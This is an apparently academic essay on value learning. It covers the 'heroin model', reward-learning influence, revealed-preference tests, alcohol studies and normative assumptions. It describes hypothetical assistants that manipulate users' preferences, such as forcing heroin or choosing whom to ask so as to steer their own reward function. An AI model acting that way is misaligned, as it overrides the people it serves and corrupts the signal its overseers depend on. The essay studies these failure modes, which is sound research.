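An assistant that can't regard preferences as something to change can still be dangerous. *Heroin model*, an earlier blog post, describes an assistant that assumes a person's reward function is a fact about the world, settled before the assistant arrived, and only tries to find out what it is. The assistant ends up forcing heroin on someone.

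The assistant chooses whether to force heroin on the person. She then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. Her response matters very little in itself, but it reveals her preferences. She will desperately seek heroin if the assistant forces it on her, and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

There are five simple reward functions, one for each response. The assistant also considers conditional ones, such as "strongly prefers heroin if I force it on her, mildly prefers to avoid it if I don't". Pairing one of the five attitudes for the first case with one for the second gives 25 combinations, 20 of which are new because the other five use the same attitude in both cases. A strong preference is worth 2 when the assistant's action satisfies it and −2 when it doesn't, and a mild one is worth 1 or −1.

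At first the assistant knows little about people, but its designers have given it sensible expectations. It gives a probability of 0.45 to a strong dislike of heroin and 0.45 to a mild dislike. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to a strong liking, forcing heroin would have an expected value of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and not forcing it would have an expected value of 1.15, so the assistant does not force heroin on her.

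Then the assistant learns exactly how people behave. Because it assumes that the person is rational, only one of its reward functions fits both of her responses, the conditional one quoted above. Under that function, forcing heroin on her is worth 2 because it satisfies a strong preference, and not forcing it is worth 1 because it satisfies a mild one, so the assistant forces it on her.

The assistant's predictions are now perfect, and they led it to the wrong decision. The post attributes the mistake to the planner the assistant assumed. If the assistant had assumed that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they value, it would have learned about her values only from her mild avoidance, not from her craving. Given its earlier expectations, it would then have assigned a probability of more than 0.8 to a simple mild dislike. Forcing heroin on her would have been worth at most −0.45,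 compared with 1 for leaving her alone. But no observation can make the assistant switch planners, because some conditional reward function will always make her behaviour consistent with perfect rationality.

### Comparing the two branches

A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in this argument. Subtracting 1,000 from the conditional reward function for everything that happens after the assistant forces heroin on the person would not change her behaviour, because she doesn't choose whether the assistant does it. But forcing heroin would then be worth −998, so the assistant wouldn't do it. Her behaviour is consistent with both versions of the reward function, so the assistant's decision depends on which one it expected beforehand.

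The post's author agreed that the assistant would need some way to put the two branches on a common scale. He had intended the strength of her craving to show how large the reward was. The commenter asked why it couldn't equally show how bad it is to go without heroin, and the author conceded the point. Another comment describes a hypothetical drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Nobody has a reason to start taking it, but anyone who has started has a very good reason to continue, so a perfectly rational person could strongly crave a drug that had only harmed them.

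They also disagreed about the post's claim that the assistant was making her preferences "easier to satisfy", and did not settle the question. The commenter pointed out that an addict might want twice as much heroin as the assistant could supply. The author thought that replacing someone's hopes for art and meaning with a single desire for heroin plainly makes her easier to satisfy.

The commenter seems right about the narrower question. The model doesn't show that an assistant with fixed preferences will manipulate people, since this depends on a constant chosen in the post. But a designer can't use behaviour to find a constant that would make the assistant safe either. The heroin-or-feast example has the same problem. If we subtract 1 from both pleasure values after an injection, heroin is worth 0 and the feast −2/3. An injected person still rationally chooses heroin, but the system should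 now leave her uninjected, which yields 1/2 instead of 0. This reverses the recommendation in the first row of the table without changing the planner or the policy.

The commenter proposed finding the constant by watching whether the person tries to cause or prevent the event that separates the branches. If she tries to prevent it, the branch where it happens is worth less to her. If she does neither, the assistant should treat the branches as equal and has no reason to interfere. This method requires that she know about the event and be able to affect it, which a secret injection prevents.

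A follow-up post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, considers scaling the two branches so that the system gains nothing by choosing between them. The system would first have to identify which reward functions are conditional, which is difficult. If T is "pleasure if injected, enjoyment if not" and T′ is "enjoyment if injected, pleasure if not", then plain pleasure is "T if injected, T′ if not". A system that started from T and T′ would therefore classify pleasure as the conditional one. A preference for simplicity might break the tie, but the post argues that this is doubtful because an opioid maximiser is much simpler than a real person.

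### Taking the reward function out of the system's control

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while already trying to maximise it. Its example is a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The child's process would meet this condition if the parents always agreed.

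The assistant in the heroin model already meets this condition. The conditional reward function was true of the person before the assistant acted, and the assistant only discovered it. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* acknowledges that such a system is technically immune to the problem but in practice still chooses which wants to create in the person.

Recent work on assistance games, in which a person knows the goal and an assistant has to infer it from what she does, makes a similar restriction explicit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for the repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together approach at least 63% of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. The person's preferences can change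 from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter what she will want. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do after an injection.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to have the system learn from what would have happened if it had followed some default policy. They compare an instruction to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour with an instruction to maximise the one that would have been there if nobody had turned the system on. The system can tamper with the first envelope by writing its own message, but it learns nothing about the second by doing so. In their simulation of the child, the default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct even when the father disagrees. If the researchers had chosen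 walking to the father as the default, the same method would have produced a doctor.

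## Whether more behavioural data can reveal manipulation

In the heroin and phone-game examples, the reader knows that the system changed what the person did. A real system may have only a record of choices, and its designers might hope that manipulated choices look different from the rest. People often say a drunken purchase made no sense, which suggests looking for incoherence.

### Coherent choices while drunk

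Economists have an exact test of whether a set of choices makes sense, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It applies to a shopper who spends a fixed budget at changing prices. If she buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. These comparisons can form a chain: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. She violates GARP if a chain leads from x to z but on another day she buys z when x would have cost her less. If x R z means that a chain leads from x to z, and p_z stands for the prices on the day she bought z, the axiom is

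$$x \, R \, z \;\Rightarrow\; p_z \cdot z \le p_z \cdot x$$

By Afriat's theorem, purchases that satisfy GARP always fit some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good. *Ever since Allais* uses the theorem to test theories of choice. Testing for GARP requires no access to the chooser's thoughts, so it can be done even with worms. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the animals choose as if maximising utility.

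Suppose Dana has a £20 gift card for a shop that sells paperbacks and scratch cards. On a sober evening, paperbacks cost £2 and scratch cards £1, and she buys 8 paperbacks and 4 scratch cards. On a drinking evening, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 paperbacks and 8 scratch cards. Each basket costs £20 when she buys it and would have cost £16 on the other evening. Each evening she turned down the basket she chose on the other evening, even though it was cheaper, so the two purchases violate GARP.

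Her sober purchases could still be consistent with one another, and so could her drinking purchases. The violation suggests that something about Dana changed between the two evenings, but it would be the same if her real values were the ones she shops by when drinking.

Drinkers' choices are fairly coherent. *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar* (Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro, 2013) compared people's choices in experiments at a bar with their blood alcohol. It tested GARP and the independence axiom, by which someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. People well above the legal limit for driving satisfied both axioms about as often as sober people did. But the drinkers chose how much to drink, so the heaviest drinkers may simply have been people who cope well with alcohol. *Is Cognitive Impairment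 Related to Violations of Rationality?* (Davis-Stober, McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by testing the same people with and without an intoxicating dose of alcohol. It tested only transitivity, by which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Alcohol played no major role in whether people violated it.

The preferences themselves may still differ. In a third experiment at the bar, Burghart's team found no relation between alcohol and men's attitudes to risk. Women with little alcohol in their blood were more risk-averse than men, but women with more alcohol tolerated more risk. The researchers estimate that the difference between the sexes would vanish at a blood alcohol level nearly twice the driving limit. A woman could therefore pass the coherence tests both sober and drunk while preferring different gambles in each state.

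Alcohol does make some choices worse. Dora's *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* reports an experiment in which 160 regular drinkers played a card game where some decks pay better than others in the long run. Intoxicated players took about eight fewer cards from the good decks. McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober's *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication* proposes that alcohol blurs people's mental picture of their options, which makes their choices less consistent. But tired or hurried people also choose inconsistently, and Dora could call some decks better only because the game has a set goal, winning money, whereas Dana's evenings have no set goal.

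A skilful manipulator would leave the person's behaviour coherent, so checking it for inconsistencies would not reveal the manipulation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model of overriding, the person perfectly maximises whatever reward function the system picked for her, so she passes consistency tests that most people sometimes fail. Consistency checks on people who rate chatbot answers have the same limitation, since a rater can be consistently wrong about what she values.

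### Alcohol has no reliable signature

A system could instead look for changes in a characteristic direction. If alcohol made everyone more reckless, impatient or selfish, the system could at least flag choices that looked like a drunk person's.

Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, gave 20 people peach juice with alcohol and 19 others peach juice with a little grappa on the rim of the glass, so that it smelled of alcohol. Another 38 did the same tasks in sessions where nobody mentioned alcohol. The participants priced lotteries, said how much extra they would want for waiting to receive €20, and decided how much of another €20 to give to Médecins Sans Frontières. They also guessed how many of 21 hidden cards would match the colour of their own; the expected number was 10.5.

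| Average | Alcohol not mentioned | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings given up to avoid risk | €1.54 | €0.59 | €1.64 |
| Extra payment for waiting eight days | €9.62 | €9.74 | €13.10 |
| Donation | €9.50 | €7.18 | €4.65 |
| Guess about the cards | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

The researchers found no overall effect of alcohol on risk-taking, but concluded that it made people more impatient and less generous. For the eight-day wait, however, the simple comparison with the placebo group was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.10). The women who drank alcohol gave up an average of €6.32 to avoid risk, while the men were slightly risk-seeking. This is the opposite of the pattern at the bar, but the alcohol group contained only eight women.

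Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, gave a random half of 82 people enough vodka to bring them to roughly the US driving limit. They too found no effect on risk-taking. But in their sharing games, people with more alcohol in their blood gave more away. The vodka group shared $8.10 on average and the control group $6.37, though this difference was not significant. The 2017 published version concludes that alcohol has little systematic effect on economic behaviour.

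*The separate effects of self‐estimated and actual alcohol intoxication on risk‐taking* (Cortés Aguilar, Espín and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment at a festival in Granada in which 71 people chose one of six lotteries. The lotteries ranged from a certain €10 to a one-in-six chance of €60, and all had an expected payoff of €10. People with more alcohol in their blood tended to pick safer lotteries. Among men and younger people, though, those who underestimated how drunk they were tended to pick riskier ones.

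The samples are small and the tasks differ, so a larger study might still find a stable pattern in patience, for example. On the present evidence, a system that took recklessness or meanness as a sign that someone had been drinking would often be wrong. It would also have no reason to treat safer gambles or larger gifts as distortions.

### An addiction that maximises a stable utility

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed that even addiction can be the best plan under a utility function that never changes, although it seems more likely to reveal manipulation because addicts keep buying something that makes their lives worse. In their model, the value of a dose depends on past consumption. Past use of a harmful drug leaves a person worse off but raises the benefit of taking more, and she allows for both effects when she plans ahead.

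In a simplified version with invented numbers, an evening's value depends on whether the person drinks that evening and whether she drank the evening before.

| | Drinks tonight | Stays sober tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Was sober last night | 7 | 5 |
| Drank last night | 4 | 0 |

Drinking raises the value of an evening by 2 if the person was sober the evening before, and by 4 if they drank. The habit therefore sustains itself, even though an evening after drinking has a lower value whether or not the person drinks again (second row).

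If each evening counts for 60% as much as the one before, a lifetime of sobriety is worth 5/0.4 = 12.5. Starting to drink and never stopping is worth 7 + 0.6 × 4/0.4 = 13, so this person starts deliberately. Another person has the same table but cares more about the future, counting each evening for 70% as much as the one before. For her, sobriety is worth 16.7 and a life of drinking 16.3, so she never starts of her own accord. Suppose a friend gets her drinking for one evening. Stopping is now worth 0.7 × 16.7 = 11.7, because she has to get through one evening worth nothing before she is back to normal. Carrying on is worth 4/0.3 = 13.3, so she carries on.

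Once both women have the habit, they behave identically, so watching them drink would never distinguish the one who chose it from the one whose friend started it. Records of their earlier evenings might help, and so might offering each woman money to stop. Even then, a learner would need to assume that both women are rational to conclude that the friend harmed the second one, because the same behaviour would also fit someone whose drinking overrides her planning.

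Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who regrets each cigarette. The rational model fits this smoker badly, because a rational addict would have no reason to think tonight's cigarette was a mistake. But only the smoker's stated regret is evidence against the model, since the smoking alone fits it well enough.

### Two cafés

The same difficulty arises when a person learns from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success that she doesn't know. On each turn, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs, picks the option with the highest rate, and updates her beliefs based on the outcome. An observer, such as an AI assistant, sees her choices but not their outcomes.

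The user may misperceive the outcomes. She perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to her to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose Dana is choosing between two cafés and has an extreme bias, u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, so most good visits seem bad to her and most bad visits seem good. The first café is good on 75% of visits but seems good on only 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%. The second is good on 25% of visits but seems good on 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 65%. Dana comes to prefer the second café.

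An unbiased customer would do the same in a town where the first café really was good on 35% of visits and the second on 65%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell the two customers apart by recording their visits, however many there are. If both customers start with the same beliefs, one is as likely as the other to pick a given café. Whichever café they pick, the visit is equally likely to seem good to both, so they are also equally likely to arrive at any given set of new beliefs. The same reasoning applies to every later visit.

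Any rule for guessing from the visits who is biased must therefore label both customers biased equally often. If it wrongly labels the unbiased customer biased 30% of the time, it wrongly labels the biased one unbiased 70% of the time. In general, at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. In simulations, including one with a similar bias (u = 0.3, v = 0.8), trained classifiers did no better than chance. An assistant choosing for Dana would still need to know whether she is biased, because she should go to the first café if she is and the second if she isn't.

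The observer in this theorem knows far more than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's. The observer knows that Dana wants good visits and how she learns, yet some ambiguity remains. This ambiguity is easier to remove, because an observer who can see the outcomes can tell the customers apart. The model assumes that a visit can be good for Dana without seeming good to her, which is reasonable if "good" means that it doesn't give her food poisoning. But if "good" means that she enjoys the coffee, one could equally say that the second café is better for her, and seeing more outcomes wouldn't settle which description is right.

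### Making an option fail on purpose

Dana's bias in the café example is static, meaning it doesn't depend on what she already believes. With confirmation bias, the more confident a person already is that an option is good, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. In one simulation by Biechy and colleagues, 1,824 of 4,000 users with this bias became stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although a better one was available.

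An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail several times in a row. Suppose a user has counted five successes and one failure for an option, so she estimates its success rate at 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has counted five successes and 17 failures, so her estimate drops to 23% and she goes elsewhere. If confirmation bias made her perceive each of these failures as a success, she would have counted 21 successes and one failure, so her estimate would rise to 95% and she would stay.

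Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced failures can bring the observer's error rate below any chosen level. In their simulations, separating the two kinds of user well took 16 rounds when the observer could also dictate what users picked, and 27 when the observer had to wait for users to pick the option themselves.

The test can fail completely for a static bias. If v = 0, the user sometimes overlooks a success but never imagines one, so she and her unbiased counterpart both perceive a forced failure as a failure and keep behaving identically. An observer who sees someone abandon a failing option therefore can't conclude that she is unbiased. Dana's v is 0.8, so she would perceive four out of five forced failures as good visits, which would distinguish her from her unbiased counterpart. The theorem doesn't give the number of failures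 needed in her case, and the researchers leave open which interventions would identify such a user.

Someone who stays may not be biased either. She might keep going to a bad café out of habit, or because her brother runs it. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, risk preferences and changing goals could all produce behaviour outside their model. They also think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They would allow tests only with consent, at low stakes, and with evidence that the user can check. Without these limits, an assistant testing whether a person's choices had been manipulated would itself distort her experience.

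### Randomising the influence

Researchers can also randomise the influence. Schilbach (2014) worked with 229 cycle-rickshaw pullers in Chennai, India, whose situation was a little like Dana's. For three weeks, all of them could save money at a high interest rate, and a randomly chosen group could also earn payments for staying sober. According to Bregu and colleagues' summary, the payments reduced drinking and made the men more willing to save. Because the group was chosen at random, the result can't be explained by the more careful men choosing to drink less.

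This is much better evidence of cause than Dana's hundred evenings. Suppose researchers randomised her drinks too and found the same saving rates as before. They could report that alcohol lowers her saving rate by 70 percentage points, or that sobriety raises it by 70. They could not tell from either figure which of her two states misrepresents her. The medication in the other version of her story would have an effect of the same size.

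Adding a placebo group separates the effect of alcohol from the effect of expecting it, but it doesn't settle this. Corazzini and colleagues found average donations of €9.50 in the control group, €7.18 in the placebo group and €4.65 in the alcohol group. The gap between the first two is nearly as large as the gap between the last two, although neither of the first two groups got drunk. The control group had also answered a recruitment email that didn't mention alcohol, so its members may have differed from the start. The experiment gives no reason to treat any one of the three averages as the measure of how generous these people really are.

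Experiments are most useful when an influence works by giving people false beliefs that researchers can check. Here, researchers could check participants' guesses about the cards, and the people who drank alcohol were no more optimistic than those who had the placebo. If the drinkers had expected 15 matching cards instead of about 10.5, most people would have blamed any extra gambling on misjudged odds. That conclusion also needs the normative assumption that choices based on false beliefs don't express a person's values, but few would object to it. The assumption doesn't help us judge a drinker who understands the odds perfectly well and wants the money sooner.

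A laboratory may also miss the influence that matters. *Environment, alcohol intoxication and overconfidence* (2023) compared people's behaviour in a bar with their behaviour in a small laboratory a week later. It attributes the difference to being drunk in a bar, and finds that alcohol alone can't explain it. To address this, researchers could also randomise the bar, the company and the television adverts.

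Even a complete set of such experiments would only reveal more of Dana's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds for a learner who knows the whole policy.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* describes two worlds with identical archives. An intervention can distinguish them, but only if they predict different responses to it. Suppose that in one world Dana values saving and alcohol overrides her, while in the other she values betting and something inhibits her when she is sober. Both worlds predict that she saves when sober and bets when drunk, even if researchers control when she drinks. Researchers could also define the two worlds so that they predict the same results for every other experiment on her behaviour.

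In the paper's example, a diarist can join a church, decline or postpone the decision. The archive contains the same messages and reported feelings in both worlds, which differ only in a preference about commitment that the diarist hasn't yet expressed. The paper's decision rule then returns "unresolved". This doesn't mean the diarist should postpone, because postponing is one of the three options and may be the wrong one. An assistant holding Dana's £20 is even less able to put off the decision, because keeping the money until the morning amounts to saving it.

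## How a normative assumption enters the inference

An assistant that has to decide what to do with Dana's £20 needs a premise that it can't get from her behaviour. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls such a premise a normative assumption, which he defines as anything that favours one pair of planner and reward function over another when both pairs produce the same policy.

### Breaking a tie between compatible pairs

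Call two of Dana's compatible pairs A and B. In A, alcohol overrides her wish to save, and in B, something inhibits her wish to bet when she is sober. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after an observation o are

$$\frac{P(A \mid o)}{P(B \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares the probabilities that the two pairs gave the observation. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so the fraction equals 1 whatever Dana does, and the odds don't change.

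A designer can break the tie by changing the starting odds, for instance to 9 to 1 in favour of A. Alternatively, the designer can start at even odds and add an extra update, such as "multiply the odds by 9 if Dana apologises for a bet". In both cases, the assistant gives A a probability of 90% once Dana has apologised. Armstrong treats the two methods as equivalent, because a designer could build the same multiplication into the starting odds of every pair that predicts an apology. In practice, one may be much easier to compute than the other.

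New kinds of data don't remove the need for such a rule. If a breathalyser shows that Dana was well over the driving limit when she placed a bet, that doesn't change the odds between the pairs, because she had been drinking according to both. The reading starts to matter when a designer adds a rule like "discount choices made above the limit". If Dana apologises the next morning, pair A explains the apology by her wish to save, and pair B explains it by whatever stops her betting when she is sober. The apology is evidence for A only if the designer assumes that apologies are sincere.

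In a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that if people label statements as true or misleading to train the system to recognise sincerity, their labels are just more human answers. If Dana labels her own statements, she can mislead the system twice, first with the statement and then with the label, and if other people label them, the system learns their opinion of her.

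### Finding values or defining them

Armstrong goes further and argues that, because nobody can deduce these rules from observation, they are part of what defines the true reward function rather than a means of getting closer to one that already existed. On this view, the rule "discount choices made above the driving limit" is neither correct nor incorrect, and the only question is whether people judge the resulting definition to be a good one.

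A commenter on *Normative assumptions* replied that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, and that a realist could accept the rest of the argument. For a realist, Dana has values whether or not anyone can find out what they are, and a normative assumption is a hypothesis about them that could be false even if everybody believed it. The realist has a point, because something can be true even if nobody can find it out. For example, a coin tossed into a furnace lands heads or tails, though nobody will ever know which.

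Some philosophers of economics also reject the idea that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) defends the view that preferences are mental states. In one example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam prefers wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Also, if a preference were just a choice, it couldn't explain that choice, because an event can't cause itself.

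This supports the realist only up to a point. Dana presumably has one mental state that leads her to save when she is sober and another that leads her to bet when she has been drinking. Even if both are real, it is still unclear which of them an assistant should serve.

The disagreement does affect how to describe two designers who choose different rules for Dana. If the rules define her reward function, the designers have measured different things, and neither has made a factual error. If the rules are hypotheses, at least one designer is wrong, but neither can use Dana's behaviour to tell whose rule is wrong.

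### Two steps in welfare economics

Economists have a version of the same problem. They traditionally infer what is good for people from what people choose, but choices often change with details that don't seem to matter. A common remedy is to set aside choices that go against a person's "true preferences", treating them as mistakes. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, objects that this can easily become circular, with economists identifying mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and inferring true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

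The circular reasoning about Dana can support either conclusion. If we assume that she truly prefers saving, we set aside her drunken bets as mistakes, and her remaining choices confirm the assumption. We could just as well assume that she truly prefers betting and treat her sober saving as the mistake, since the choices left over would then confirm that she prefers betting.

Bernheim doubts that people have existing true preferences. He thinks they weigh the parts of their experience only when they need to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on the circumstances. He therefore has the analyst first decide which choices merit deference, then build a ranking from those choices even if they conflict.

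The ranking comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), which calls x unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, they are unranked. Suppose the amount someone will accept for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on how the question is put. Bernheim concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her, and doesn't try to work out which amount is right.

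He also gives a theorem that P* is the only relation with three properties. P* never forms a cycle, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y over x, and it never implies that she could have improved on a choice the analyst has accepted. Analysts who want all three properties must therefore rank options by P*, so they can disagree only about which choices to accept.

The simplified Dana always saves when sober and always bets when drinking, so how P* ranks saving and betting depends entirely on which of her choices the analyst accepts. If the analyst accepts all of them, P* does not rank the two. If the analyst drops the choices she made while drinking, P* ranks saving above betting, and if the analyst drops the sober ones, P* ranks betting above saving.

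### When a choice counts as a mistake

To avoid this circularity, Bernheim defines a mistake without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood what her options would lead to, given the information she had, and would choose a different option in a setting where she understood them. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as containing bananas, when it contains pears. This is a mistake if, after looking inside, she would take the red box of apples. If she would still take the pears, her choice was not a mistake, even though she based it on a false belief.

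The same definition works for investments. Suppose Norman will pay up to $12 for an asset that turns $10 into about $24 by compounding at 6% a day for 15 days, and up to $15 for one that promises $24 in 15 days. The assets are equivalent, so the description must have affected him, but this alone doesn't show which price is wrong. If he also fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim would exclude his decisions about the first asset and conclude that he could lose up to $3 by misjudging it.

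Applied to alcohol, the definition excludes only choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as misjudged odds, so Dana's drunken bets might count in full. (Bernheim does exclude some choices made around addictive drugs, on the basis of neural evidence.)

The definition is itself a normative assumption, since it gives authority to choices that people make with a correct understanding. So is Bernheim's premise that people choose what they judge to be best for themselves, which rules out the negated planner from the start. Bernheim considers an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, prefers it but is always governed by habit. He rejects this claim unless there is some setting in which the habit doesn't govern Norman's choice. What Norman orders can't show that Bernheim is right, though most people would agree with him.

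A complete model of how someone chooses wouldn't remove the need for these judgements either. Suppose a shopper gives every product two scores, discards those below a cut-off on one score, and takes whichever remaining product is highest on the other. If the cut-off applies to quality and the other score measures how eye-catching a product is, she settles for the most eye-catching product that is good enough. If the cut-off applies to how eye-catching a product is and the other score measures quality, she takes her favourite among the products she notices. Bernheim uses this model to show that economists can agree completely about someone's behaviour and still disagree about her welfare.

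Deferring to a person's consistent choices can also mean endorsing ones that leave him worse off. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a man for whom a drink is worth 1 and being drunk is worth −2. He acts as if drinking won't change his state, so a drink always looks better by 1. He ends up with −1 when he could have had 0 by staying sober. Because he drinks every time, P* ranks drinking above not drinking. Bernheim could exclude these choices if the man expected to stay sober, but showing that would require evidence about his beliefs.

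Dalton and Ghosal show that in special cases choice data alone can reveal this kind of error, if an economist observes the person in two different situations. But their model assumes that people either foresee how their actions will affect their state of mind or ignore the effect, and that they never aim for what they like least. The data can identify the error only because these assumptions rule out other ways of deciding that would explain the same choices.

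Sometimes the choice of rule makes little difference. Bernheim and two colleagues studied default contributions to American workplace pensions. Workers behave as if opting out of the default were extremely costly, and economists disagree about whether to count this apparent cost. But only workers who opt out incur it, and on average their apparent costs are much lower than those of workers who stay. Counting the cost in full therefore leads to similar conclusions as discounting it heavily. A designer could run the same check on an exclusion rule by testing whether the assistant would act differently without it, as it would in Dana's case.

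### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists are more ambitious than Bernheim and try to work out what a person would have chosen if nothing had distorted her reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They say economists use the shell's psychology to explain errors but assume the inner agent is rational without giving any psychological account of it.

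An experiment with coffee mugs shows why removing errors may not leave a definite preference. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so something seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

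In another experiment, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day they choose seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week, but rationality alone gives them no reason to prefer an apple to a Mars bar.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If several companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price whatever her opinion of them. There is no such ranking for Dana's choice between saving and betting, or for the choice between snacks. Defining "Dana without distortion" as Dana without alcohol already assumes that alcohol is the distortion.

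Defenders of purification have modified the idea. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'*, their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes keeping purified preferences without an inner agent by relying on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology, but Dana's attitudes could fit together around either saving or betting, so we couldn't choose between them by coherence alone.

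### Copying the way people read each other

People judge what others want all day long. They often agree, and their judgements are good enough to get by on. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some priors, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn by watching each other. They reject the simpler conclusion it might seem to support, that a machine could just copy people's judgements.

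In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong returns to the poker player who might want either Bob's money or Bob himself. Readers had pointed out that her behaviour outside that one hand would soon reveal her motive, for instance how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong replies that we interpret those signs with a detailed model of how people work. There could be an agent who loves Bob yet behaves in every situation like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because that agent wouldn't be human in the sense we are used to. He calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests extracting the assumptions that people already make.

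Researchers have so far written these assumptions themselves. Evans, Abels and their colleagues used short lists of possible failings, and Shah and colleagues gave their neural network a near-optimal starting point. Both are in effect priors over planners.

The assumptions that ordinary people use are harder to write down. The sequel to *Normative assumptions* suggests that we call a change in behaviour irrational when we think its cause shouldn't matter. People offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and nearly everyone regards this as a bias. Armstrong expects they would also offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. He would call that difference in price perfectly rational if the exchange were broadcast to the world, and somewhere between biased and rational if it were private. To classify Dana's bets this way, one has to decide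 whether a few glasses of wine are more like the irrelevant number or the compliment.

People don't always agree on such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of gambles in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone designing a machine to copy human judgement therefore has to choose whose judgement it copies, and whether to use the judgement people make before or after hearing the argument.

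A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a deeper problem, which is that people's method of inferring preferences is just as unidentifiable as the preferences. Suppose a system tries to learn Dana's preferences from her sister, who says that Dana "isn't herself" when she drinks. The sister's remarks are also behaviour. She may be saying what she believes, being polite, or making a mistake that she would correct if she thought for longer. The system can learn to predict her remarks, but it needs another normative assumption to separate her method from her errors.

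Armstrong agreed that extracting people's methods is no easier than extracting their preferences. But he thinks a method, once learned, would work for everyone, whereas learning one person's values reveals nobody else's. He also thinks the problem can be solved by looking inside the brain, where people model situations and label some outcomes as better than others. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the approach assumes that these labels correspond to what the person values. Anyone using it also has to establish whose labels they are. When Dana's sister imagines what Dana wants, the sister's brain contains a small model of Dana with its own labels, and the commenter pointed out that those aren't the sister's preferences.

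### Judgements of the true self

Observers may agree about Dana because they understand her, or because they share a moral outlook. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested something close to this in 2014. They described people who had changed, and asked participants how far each change reflected the person's "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of who they are. Participants were more likely to see the true self in moral improvement than in moral decline. In another study, liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes towards their own political values.

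In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans recruited online. They asked participants to imagine someone different from themselves in almost every way, and found both patterns again. The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

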